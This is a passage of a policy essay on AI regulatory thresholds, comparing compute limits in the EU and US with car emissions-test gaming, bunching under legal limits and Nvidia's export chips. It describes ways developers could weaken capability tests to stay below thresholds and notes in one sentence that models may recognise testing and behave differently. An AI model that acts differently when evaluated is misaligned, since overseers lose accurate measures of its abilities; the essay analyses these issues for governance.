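| Ho and colleagues (2025), lowest | None | 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.83-fold | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), central | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 |
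| Ho and colleagues (2025), highest | 50-fold | 8 × 10^19 |

The last row is not believable, since OpenAI probably used more than that to train GPT-2 in 2019, and that model struggled to write a coherent page. The middle three rows are all plausible and differ by a factor of 24. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. As an example of the effect, it notes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on various tests.

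*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a related estimate, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. This estimate mainly measures the cost of running a model at a given level of ability, so it is more relevant to inference than to training thresholds.

### More models above the line

Better methods let capable models stay under a compute threshold, but more models exceed it as training budgets grow. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

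When the EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, the leading model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 to train. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that it judged to be over the threshold and another 22 that it thought were under but could not rule out. Many developers don't publish enough to calculate training compute, so Epoch AI often infers it from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator would have the developer's own records, but outsiders often can't tell whether a model is over the threshold.

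Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the count for the American threshold of 10^26 under three assumptions about investment and competition:

| Scenario | Largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 by 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
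| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

These figures cover only publicly known models that are notable, for example because many people use them. They also count all versions built on one training run as one model. The undercount gets worse as a threshold falls behind the frontier. In 2025 at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations, but only 156 of them counted as notable.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Both forecasts imply that a category meant for a handful of models will soon hold dozens or hundreds. The number of companies will grow more slowly because a large developer releases many models, and it can cover them all with one safety framework. In the three American states, the revenue test also spares small companies the heavier duties.

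### Whether a threshold should rise or fall

A compute threshold has to fall as methods improve if it is to keep covering every model as capable as those of 2023, but it has to rise as budgets grow if it is to keep covering only the leading models.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. California defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm. A model that can help cause that much harm doesn't become safer when a rival trains a larger one, which supports a falling threshold. The EU instead defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports a rising one.

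Millions of people have used models of GPT-4's ability since 2023 without a catastrophe of the kind these laws describe. If that ability has proved fairly safe, regulators can reasonably stop worrying about models that merely match it. But as training becomes more efficient, raising a threshold tenfold increases the effective compute it allows by much more than tenfold. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every eight months, a model trained with just under 10^26 operations in 2026 has an effective compute of about 2.3 × 10^27 in 2023 terms. Moving the European threshold up tenfold would therefore exempt models with more than 200 times the effective compute of those it exempted in 2023.

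### The EU's unused power

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the Act contains no formula for automatic adjustment, so the threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it.

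*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states that September on an update to the threshold. France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on AI risk, also favoured revising it. In February 2026, an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The note gave low priority to work on the other criteria for systemic risk, which could help the Commission regulate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

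Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The Center for Data Innovation still gave 10^25 as the threshold in late August. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a meeting of the Commission and member states on November 18 and mentions no change. At the start of December 2026, the threshold was apparently still the one legislators had agreed three years earlier.

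Delaying updates to the threshold has some advantages. A stable number lets companies plan, and the Commission can exempt harmless models above it case by case. But each exemption takes work, and with dozens of eligible models the Commission may spend much of its time on those that matter least. Giving an official the authority to update the threshold is not enough to prevent drift if nothing requires the official to use it.

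### California's review and the draft federal bill

Unlike the European Commission, which can postpone a review indefinitely, California's Department of Technology must assess the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend any changes. But the department has less power than the Commission, because only the legislature can change the threshold.

A dispute in Washington in the autumn of 2026 showed how far opinions differ on where to set a compute threshold. In October, Politico obtained a federal safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. A company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to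 President Trump, objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

Sacks repeated the objection on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller competitors.

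Sacks is right that training with 10^25 operations no longer puts a model at the frontier. On Nvidia's H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, that many operations would take about 7 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, this costs some $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But this concern is more about the size of companies than the danger of their models, and a revenue test like California's would address much of it without raising the compute threshold. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 is also considerably more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with the smaller developers and Sacks belongs to an industry that invests in them.

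### Fixed, indexed and relative thresholds

Legislators could write the adjustment into the law. An indexed threshold would change each year by a set formula, as tax bands in some countries rise with inflation. A frontier-relative threshold would be a fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

Suppose a law sets a threshold of 10^25 in 2023, the compute needed halves every eight months, and the largest run in 2026 uses 10^27 operations. After three years the options look like this:

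| Type of threshold | Value in 2026 | Effective compute of a model just below it, in 2023 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Indexed to efficiency | 4.4 × 10^23 | 10^25 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 |

A fixed threshold is the simplest kind, and a developer knows years ahead whether the law will apply. Its weakness is that it covers more models over time, while the models below it also become more capable.

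Indexing the threshold to efficiency holds the permitted ability steady in principle, but only if officials know how fast efficiency is improving. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year instead of halving every eight months, the threshold would now be 4.6 × 10^22 operations. The rate also depends on which design is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the efficiency of a series of models grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against the design that preceded the transformer, but does not grow at all against a standard transformer. Lawyers for each side could therefore pick the baseline that suited them. Even a perfect index would still cover hundreds of models, many of them from small companies, because so many developers can now afford 4.4 × 10^23 operations.

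A frontier-relative threshold keeps the number of models it covers manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But a developer would have to know how much compute its rivals had used, and many keep that secret. One very large run could also exempt every other model, including the same company's smaller ones. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by collecting the compute figures in confidence and publishing a new threshold each January.

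A relative threshold shares a deeper weakness with intensity targets. It measures a model against something that keeps growing, so a regulator can apply it correctly every year while the ability of unregulated models rises without limit. If the largest run grew fivefold a year for another three years and methods kept improving at their current pace, the models just below the threshold would have about 2,800 times the effective compute of those just below it today. Unlike an intensity target, which requires some improvement each year, a relative threshold requires nothing of the models below it.

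A law could use a relative threshold for the full duties and a lower fixed threshold for notification, so that regulators would at least know which capable models existed. The Center for Data Innovation would go further and have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Regulators would then not need to guess how fast efficiency is improving, but they would depend on the quality of the tests for those capabilities.

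## Car emissions tests and AI benchmark thresholds

A threshold based on dangerous capabilities is only as reliable as the tests used to measure them. European car regulation shows what can happen when companies know a law's test in advance. In 2009 the EU adopted limits on the average CO2 emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells, and it uses laboratory tests to check compliance. Since then, emissions have fallen much more in the laboratory than on the road.

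### How a car gets its official figure

Fuel use depends on the driver, the weather and the traffic, so every car model must follow the same fixed cycle of speeds. Engineers first let the car roll to a stop on an outdoor track and calculate the air and tyre resistance from its deceleration. They then put the car on rollers in a laboratory, set the rollers to the same resistance, and measure the exhaust while a driver follows the cycle.

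A petrol car emits about 23 grams of CO2 per kilometre (g/km) for each litre of fuel it uses per 100 kilometres. A car that uses 5 litres in the test and 6 on the road has an official figure of 114 g/km and real emissions of 137 g/km. Researchers call this difference the gap and express it as a percentage of the official figure, here 20 per cent.

Until 2017 the EU tested cars with the New European Driving Cycle, which was not designed to measure fuel use. Manufacturers could choose tyres that roll easily, a favourable track and good weather for the outdoor test. In the laboratory they could start with a fully charged battery, use special driving techniques and fit parts that differed from those in the cars they sold.

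The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, has followed the gap since 2012. Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues (2015) estimated in its *From Laboratory to Road* series what lay behind the gap in 2014:

| Cause | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Choices in the outdoor test of air and tyre resistance | About a quarter |
| Choices in the laboratory test | More than half |
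| Technologies that save more fuel in the test than on the road, such as stop-start systems | About a tenth |
| Air conditioning and other equipment that the test ignores | About a tenth |

The first two rows mostly show gaming. In an earlier report, ICCT (2013) stressed that nothing in its analysis suggested illegal conduct, since manufacturers appeared to be using tolerances the procedure allowed. The last row is closer to drift, because air conditioning spread for reasons unrelated to the test.

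### Real technology and gaming

Tietge and colleagues combined fuel records for nearly 600,000 cars from 11 sources, including company fuel cards and Spritmonitor.de, a website where German drivers log their fuel use. The average gap between official and real-world fuel use rose from 8 per cent for cars from 2001 to 40 per cent for those from 2014. Changes in driving habits are unlikely to explain the rise, because the gap widened especially fast after 2007–2008, when several governments began taxing cars by their official CO2 figure and the EU was preparing its limits, and it tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model.

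*Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020) separates real improvements in car emissions from gaming. The official emissions of new cars fell by 14 per cent between 2007 and 2011, although the cars became slightly heavier and more powerful. Reynaert estimated how quickly emissions fell for a car of given size, weight and power. After the EU announced its limits in 2007, the yearly improvement in official figures rose by about 2.4 percentage points. When he repeated the calculation with on-road fuel use, based on 22 million filling-station visits by 12,000 drivers, he found that the yearly improvement had risen by only about 0.7 points.

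Reynaert concludes that about 30 per cent of the additional improvement came from real technology and 70 per cent from gaming. VoxEU's *The welfare impact of emission standards on the EU automobile market* gives a similar estimate from related research, that around 65 per cent of the laboratory gains since the policy began were false. In Reynaert's simulation of the policy, actual emissions fall by 5 per cent, against a target of 18 per cent. His definition of gaming includes illegal "defeat devices", software that switches the engine to a special programme during a test, so some of the 70 per cent was unlawful. Car buyers may still have gained overall, because gaming costs manufacturers less than real technology and keeps prices down, as Reynaert and Sallee (2021) argue in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*

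### The new test and plug-in hybrids

Between 2017 and 2020 the EU phased in a stricter test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) found that, for cars registered in 2018, the gap between official and real-world CO2 values was 32.7 per cent on the old test and 7.7 per cent on the new one. By 2022 the gap on the new test had grown to 14.1 per cent. A later report of the same title (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) revised this with newer data from the website used in the first report. It put the gap at about 12 per cent in 2023 and found that it stopped growing in 2024. The new test therefore removed most of the gap, and only a small part has returned.

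Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap. These cars run on a battery that owners can charge from a socket, and on a petrol or diesel engine when the battery is empty. Their official figure depends on an assumption about how often each happens. Leaving out the fuel that the engine sometimes burns in electric mode, the calculation is roughly

official emissions = (1 − assumed electric share) × emissions with the engine running

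Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits 150 g/km when running on its engine, and the rules assume that it covers 80 per cent of its distance on electricity. Its official figure is then 30 g/km. If the owner seldom charges it and drives only 20 per cent of the distance on electricity, it emits 120 g/km, four times the official figure.

Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more than their official figures. For those registered in 2023, the gap was 401 per cent, meaning they emitted about five times the official figure, although the data cover only 16 per cent of that year's plug-in hybrids. The gap can grow even when real emissions don't, because the official figures assume a higher electric share for cars with a longer battery range. In the example, a bigger battery might raise that share from 80 to 90 per cent. The official figure would then halve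 to 15 g/km, and the gap would rise from 300 to 700 per cent even if the owner drove and charged as before.

Under this assumption, each plug-in hybrid a manufacturer sells lowers its official average, even if the manufacturer adjusts nothing in the laboratory. Volvo's average gap for 2021–2023 was about 16 per cent without its plug-in hybrids and 163 per cent with them. The Commission revised the calculation in 2025 and plans another correction in 2027. According to New Energy World, an early draft in the European Parliament would freeze later corrections.

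### Fuel meters on the road

The European Commission acknowledges that how well its targets work depends on how well test values represent real driving. For this reason, new cars with combustion engines have had to carry a meter since 2021 that records the fuel they burn and the distance they travel. According to the European Environment Agency, the law requires the Commission to monitor this data and check that test values remain representative. Garages read the meters during repairs if the owner agrees, and some cars send the data wirelessly. New models approved under the latest EU standard have had to send it wirelessly since November 29, 2026.

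Díaz and colleagues analysed readings from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. For cars other than plug-in hybrids, the gap between official and real-world figures rose from 18 to 19 per cent. These gaps are 5 to 7 percentage points larger than those on Spritmonitor.de, probably because the website's users mostly drive their own cars and company cars tend to have larger gaps.

Across all new cars, official emissions fell by 28 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while estimated real emissions fell by 15 per cent. Most of the real improvement came from battery-electric cars. Without them, official emissions fell by 16 per cent and real emissions by only 1 per cent. These estimates probably understate the real cuts, because the 2018 figure relies on the website and the 2023 figure on the meters, which give higher readings. If meters would also have shown 2018 cars emitting 6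 per cent more than the website data did, the real cut without battery-electric cars would be about 7 per cent, less than half the official cut.

The readings could also be used to remove the reward for gaming. The Commission has to assess a mechanism that would adjust manufacturers' results from 2030, and the ICCT's researchers say the data would allow it to start in 2027. In a simple version, if a manufacturer had a target of 90 g/km and its gap grew from 10 to 15 per cent, its target would fall to about 86 g/km (90 × 1.10 ÷ 1.15), so it would gain nothing from the wider gap.

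### When carmakers wanted worse results

Manufacturers usually want a low CO2 figure, but for a short time they had a reason to want a high one. The EU planned to define its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 baseline measured with the new test, so a higher baseline would make the targets easier to meet.

In 2018 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined 114 sets of results. BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reports that manufacturers had declared values averaging 4.5 per cent above their own measurements. Under the old test, they typically declared about 4 per cent less than they measured. A Commission paper quoted by Transport & Environment, a campaign group, described manufacturers using depleted batteries and different gear changes to burn more fuel in the new test. Carmakers denied inflating their results.

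The EU responded by basing the starting point on measured values instead of declared ones. In *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles*, Suarez, Komnos and colleagues (2023) calculated the starting point as 110.1 g/km, which gives a 2025 target of 93.6 g/km. A starting point 4.5 per cent higher would have loosened that target to 97.8 g/km. Using measured values makes over-declaring pointless, but it doesn't correct for tests run with a flat battery.

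### AI rules that depend on test results

Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists the criteria on which the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold. Some are counts, such as the model's parameters, training data and users. A model is presumed to have a large market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Another criterion covers benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, and other evaluations of what a model can do. This criterion includes how many tasks the model can handle without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.

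The annex names no particular benchmark and sets no threshold score. Developers therefore can't tune a model to stay below one, but they also can't predict when the Commission will act. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model on these criteria.

Companies' own capability thresholds depend more directly on tests. The industry also uses benchmarks to define frontier models. Rijo quotes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which defines them as models that outperform all models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities.

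These uses reverse the usual incentive. A developer that wants customers benefits from high scores in programming or science, but a high score on a test of help with biological weapons brings extra costs and may delay a release. The same testing choices can serve either purpose:

| Choice | To attract customers | To stay below a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | Many, counting the best | One |
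| Tools and thinking time | As much as helps | As little as seems reasonable |
| Version of the model | The most capable | One trained to refuse dangerous requests |
| Test questions found in the training data | Leave them in | Remove them |

Removing material from the training data can also make a model safer. Removing a whole field of dangerous biology may reduce the model's knowledge of it, much as a better engine reduces the fuel a car burns. But if the developer removes only the test questions, the model's score falls while the danger stays the same.

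### How scores become unreliable

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet and then in training data, so a model may remember an answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new questions to match a popular mathematics benchmark. Some model families did noticeably worse on the new questions, while the leading models showed little difference.

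SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real software projects, was one of the most widely quoted measures of coding ability. OpenAI helped create it in 2024. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026). Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. A regulator that had tied a duty to this benchmark could not have known whether the scores were too high or too low.

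Developers can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. The site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the study. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could instead publish the lowest score, which would on average be about 20 points too low.

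Weak testing can unintentionally hide an ability. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, revisited a Meta benchmark that tests whether language models can exploit faulty programs. Models had previously done badly on it. The team let them reason at length, run code, use a debugger and make several attempts. According to its *Project Naptime* report, the top score on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 per cent. The programs were small and artificial, so a perfect score didn't show that the models could break into real systems. But a company with a threshold at 50 per cent would have reached opposite conclusions from the two versions of the test. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

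Most of this evidence concerns scores that developers wanted to be high. There is little direct evidence of a developer weakening a test to avoid safeguards, and some companies have declared that their models crossed a threshold. When OpenAI classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology, it said that it and partners including the American and British government testing institutes had spent 5,000 hours trying to provoke harmful behaviour (Rijo). That is a substantial effort, but it doesn't show how much of the model's ability the testers found. The evidence on cars also covers decades in which a better result was worth a lot of money, whereas AI capability thresholds have existed only since 2023.

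### Anthropic's judgement on biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns help with existing weapons, and the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached it, according to *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). The higher one concerns novel weapons, and in November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who closely follows AI developers' safety reports, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

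The higher threshold is hard to test because it concerns weapons that don't exist yet. Testers can grade answers about a known weapon against what experts already know, but they have no such reference for a new one, and building the weapon to check would be indefensible. A company has to infer the danger from expert opinion and from performance on related, harmless tasks. That leaves more room for judgement than a car test does, and the company making the judgement also pays for the safeguards.

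Suppose three successive models score 30, 35 and 40 per cent on a set of related tasks, and the threshold is 60 per cent. The company would expect several more releases before it had to be ready. If the next model scores 75 per cent, the company would still find this by testing before release, but by then it has trained the model and its staff may already be using it.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety. In the example, the company could introduce its safeguards at 45 per cent instead of 60. That would help if the test understated the model's ability by 10 points or if scores kept rising slowly. To guard against a jump from 40 to 75 per cent, which would pass both thresholds at once, the company would need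 to have the safeguards ready before it trained the model.

### What could serve as AI's fuel meter

A fuel meter is a good check because a car burns fuel on almost every trip, and the meter records it in the same units as the test. Dangerous help from an AI model is much rarer. Suppose a provider reviews 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no serious case. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, with 95 per cent confidence. If the provider handles 100 million conversations a day, there could be up to 3,000 serious cases daily. Reviewing conversations also raises the same privacy problem as inference metering, and it doesn't reveal abilities that no user has tried to draw out.

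Repeated independent testing after release would give a better measure of a model's ability. Testers could give the released version the best tools available at the time and compare its score with the developer's original one. The American and British institutes already test some models before release, but they do so by agreement with the companies. A regulator would need a right of access, including to versions without the usual refusals, because users may find ways around the refusals.

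A regulator could use the results to make a correction like the one proposed for cars. If a developer reported 30 per cent before release and outsiders later reached 45 per cent with the same model, the regulator could add 15 points to the developer's score for its next model, so that weak testing would bring no lasting advantage. The correction would be rough, since some of the 15 points might come from tools that nobody had at release, and the next model might have a different gap.

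Correction is also less useful for AI than for cars. A manufacturer whose cars emitted too much can partly make up for it by selling cleaner ones later, because warming depends on total emissions. Stricter testing of the next AI model cannot undo an attack that an earlier one enabled, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

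## Products designed to fall just under a legal limit

A manufacturer can get a better result by changing the product instead of the test. Many rules encourage this because they set a threshold at which a duty or benefit begins all at once, so moving a product slightly past it can be worth a lot of money.

Suppose a factory needs a permit costing $1 million a year if it emits 100 tonnes or more of some pollutant, and pays nothing below that. A factory that would have emitted 102 tonnes can avoid the permit by cutting 3. One that emits 200 would have to halve its emissions, so it probably pays. More factories than usual therefore emit just under 100 tonnes, and fewer emit just over. Economists call this bunching, and they measure the response by counting the extra factories just below the limit. If a one-tonne band normally contains about 10 factories and the band just below 100 contains 40,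 about 30 factories have changed their emissions because of the rule.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan sets easier fuel economy targets for heavier cars. Until the government revised the classes in 2009, a car weighing just under 1,520 kg had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, while one at 1,520 kg had a target of 10.5. Each manufacturer had to reach the average of its cars' targets, so adding a few kilograms to one model could lower the target for the whole company.

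Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined every version of every new car sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They sorted the cars by weight into 10-kilogram bands and fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the steps to estimate how many cars there would have been at each step without the rule. At 1,520 kg they found about 390 entries in the data, where the curve predicted about 105. At 2,020 kg the actual count was eight and a half times the prediction. When the government moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved with them, which is strong evidence that the rule caused them.

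Carmakers had made about 10 per cent of the cars heavier, by 110 kg on average, to reach an easier class. The real weight gain may be larger, because Ito and Sallee assumed that no car moved up more than one class. The extra weight makes a car burn more fuel and makes it more dangerous to anyone it hits. They roughly estimate that it causes about 100 additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

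If the target varied smoothly with weight instead of in steps, cars would no longer cluster at the thresholds, but manufacturers would still have an incentive to add weight because each extra kilogram would make the target slightly easier. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports that Japan's system costs twice as much as a single target for all cars would if manufacturers could trade credits.

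### Emissions rules with a step

European cement makers also had a reason to keep output above a threshold. From 2013 the EU carbon market gave each plant free allowances based on its past output, but halved them if the plant had produced less than half its past level the year before. A plant that once made 1 million tonnes of clinker, the material whose production causes most of cement's emissions, might now need only 400,000. By making another 100,000 tonnes, it would keep allowances worth €2.9 million at the 2012 price of about €8 each. Covering the extra emissions would cost it only €640,000.

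*EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) studied 246 plants and estimated that in 2012 this rule led to 6.4 million tonnes of unnecessary clinker and 5.8 million tonnes of CO2. Companies exported the surplus, shifted production between plants or put more clinker in their cement. The response was strongest in Spain and Greece, where construction had collapsed. The rule reduced excess free allowances by 6.4 million, but allocating them in proportion to output would have removed another 40 million.

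Cut-offs that exempt small emitters give companies a reason to stay below them. California's carbon market exempts most plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, found a cluster of firms just below that figure in 2013, the market's first year, and none in 2011. The cluster disappears when only firms already present in 2011 are compared, so it came mainly from new entrants, which can choose their equipment with the cut-off in mind. The evidence is only suggestive, because a statistical test found a significant break at the cut-off in only four later years. Firms below the cut-off also produced only about 1 per cent of the emissions in the data, so even heavy clustering would do little harm to the climate.

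The EU carbon market covers combustion plants with a heat input above 20 megawatts. Bogachev and Venmans (2026), in *The Effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on Emissions*, argue that companies could not resize their plants to avoid it because capacity is hard to change. That is plausible for an existing boiler, but the Californian result suggests that a company planning a new plant might respond differently.

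Staying below a cut-off isn't always gaming. The US Clean Air Act imposes stricter rules on plants with the potential to emit 100 tonnes or more of certain local pollutants a year, and lower cut-offs apply in some badly polluted areas. Engineers calculate that potential from a plant's design, its pollution controls and any limits on its operating hours. *Size-Based Environmental Regulation* (Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker, 2025) reports preliminary results for some 46,000 plants, with clear clusters just below these cut-offs. A plant that fits a filter to cut its potential emissions from 105 tonnes to 99 avoids the stricter rules, but it also pollutes less.

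### Nvidia's chips for China

American export limits offer the clearest AI example of products built to fit under a threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it reached two limits at once:

- a performance score of 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes
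- a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips

Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 (312 × 16) and exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it announced the H800, a similarly modified version of the much faster H100.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Memory speed (terabytes per second) |
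|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for the 2022 limits | 312 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, for the 2022 limits | 989 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, for the 2023 limits | 148 | 900 | 4.0 |

The A800 and H800 lost none of the arithmetic speed that AI training depends on. Jobs that fitted on one chip ran as fast as before, and only jobs spread over many chips slowed down. Industry experts told Reuters in 2023 that the H800 would probably take 10 to 30 per cent longer than the H100 on some AI tasks. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, still expected the H800 to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software it had written to use the slower links efficiently. The two chips were mostly a way of gaming the limit, because they put Chinese developers only slightly behind.

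In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the link limit and made a score of 4,800 enough to restrict a chip, which stopped sales of both chips. It also began to regulate performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this, a company could have replaced one chip scoring 16,000 with four smaller ones scoring 4,000 each.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368 (148 × 16) on a chip of 814 square millimetres, for a density of 2.9. At that density, a score of 2,400 would have required Nvidia to notify the government before exporting the chip to China, so the company kept the score 1.3 per cent below that. Nvidia also removed about a tenth of the processing cores from its best graphics card for gamers, which lowered the card's score from about 5,300 to 4,700.

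The H20 gave up far more performance than its predecessors. A developer would need nearly seven of them to match the arithmetic of one H100, so the limit largely worked for training. Inference, however, is often limited by memory speed, because a model has to fetch its parameters from memory to write each token of an answer. The H20's memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's, and no limit covered memory speed. The 2023 rule therefore permitted a chip well suited to long chains of reasoning, which became much more important over the next two years.

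### From fixed limits to licences

The United States halted H20 sales in April 2025, then let them resume three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it went further and agreed to consider licences for the H200, a successor to the H100 with the same arithmetic speed and faster memory. Nvidia did not have to weaken this chip, but the United States collected a 25 per cent tariff by routing the chips through its own territory.

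In July an American commerce official said that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China itself was holding back most deliveries. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first approved shipments to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

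On November 17 Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's newer, banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad.

Deciding licences case by case gives manufacturers no exact number to design towards, but it leaves everyone less certain. For example, the treatment of the H20 changed twice in three months, though the chip stayed the same.

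### Whether training runs cluster

If the AI laws had a similar effect, an unusual number of training runs would end just under the thresholds of 10^25 operations in Europe or 10^26 in the United States. Nobody appears to have published a test for this like the one for Japanese cars, and there is too little public data to tell whether it is happening.

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) collected estimates for several well-known models, including these:

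| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 |

None of these is just below the European threshold, but developers trained all four before the duties began. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 in early 2025, a few months before Epoch AI counted 33. Many developers were clearly willing to cross the threshold, but these counts can't show whether others stopped short of it.

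Most leading developers don't publish their training compute, so outsiders would have to look for a cluster in estimates. Epoch AI's estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2, so a model trained with 9.5 × 10^24 operations could appear anywhere between about 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25. Errors of that size would spread a real cluster too widely to detect.

The small number of AI models also makes threshold avoidance hard to detect. Suppose 100 models lie between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only about two would fall between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25. If developers' efforts to stay below 10^25 doubled that number, the resulting four or five could easily occur by chance. Ito and Sallee had data on more than a thousand car versions for every year.

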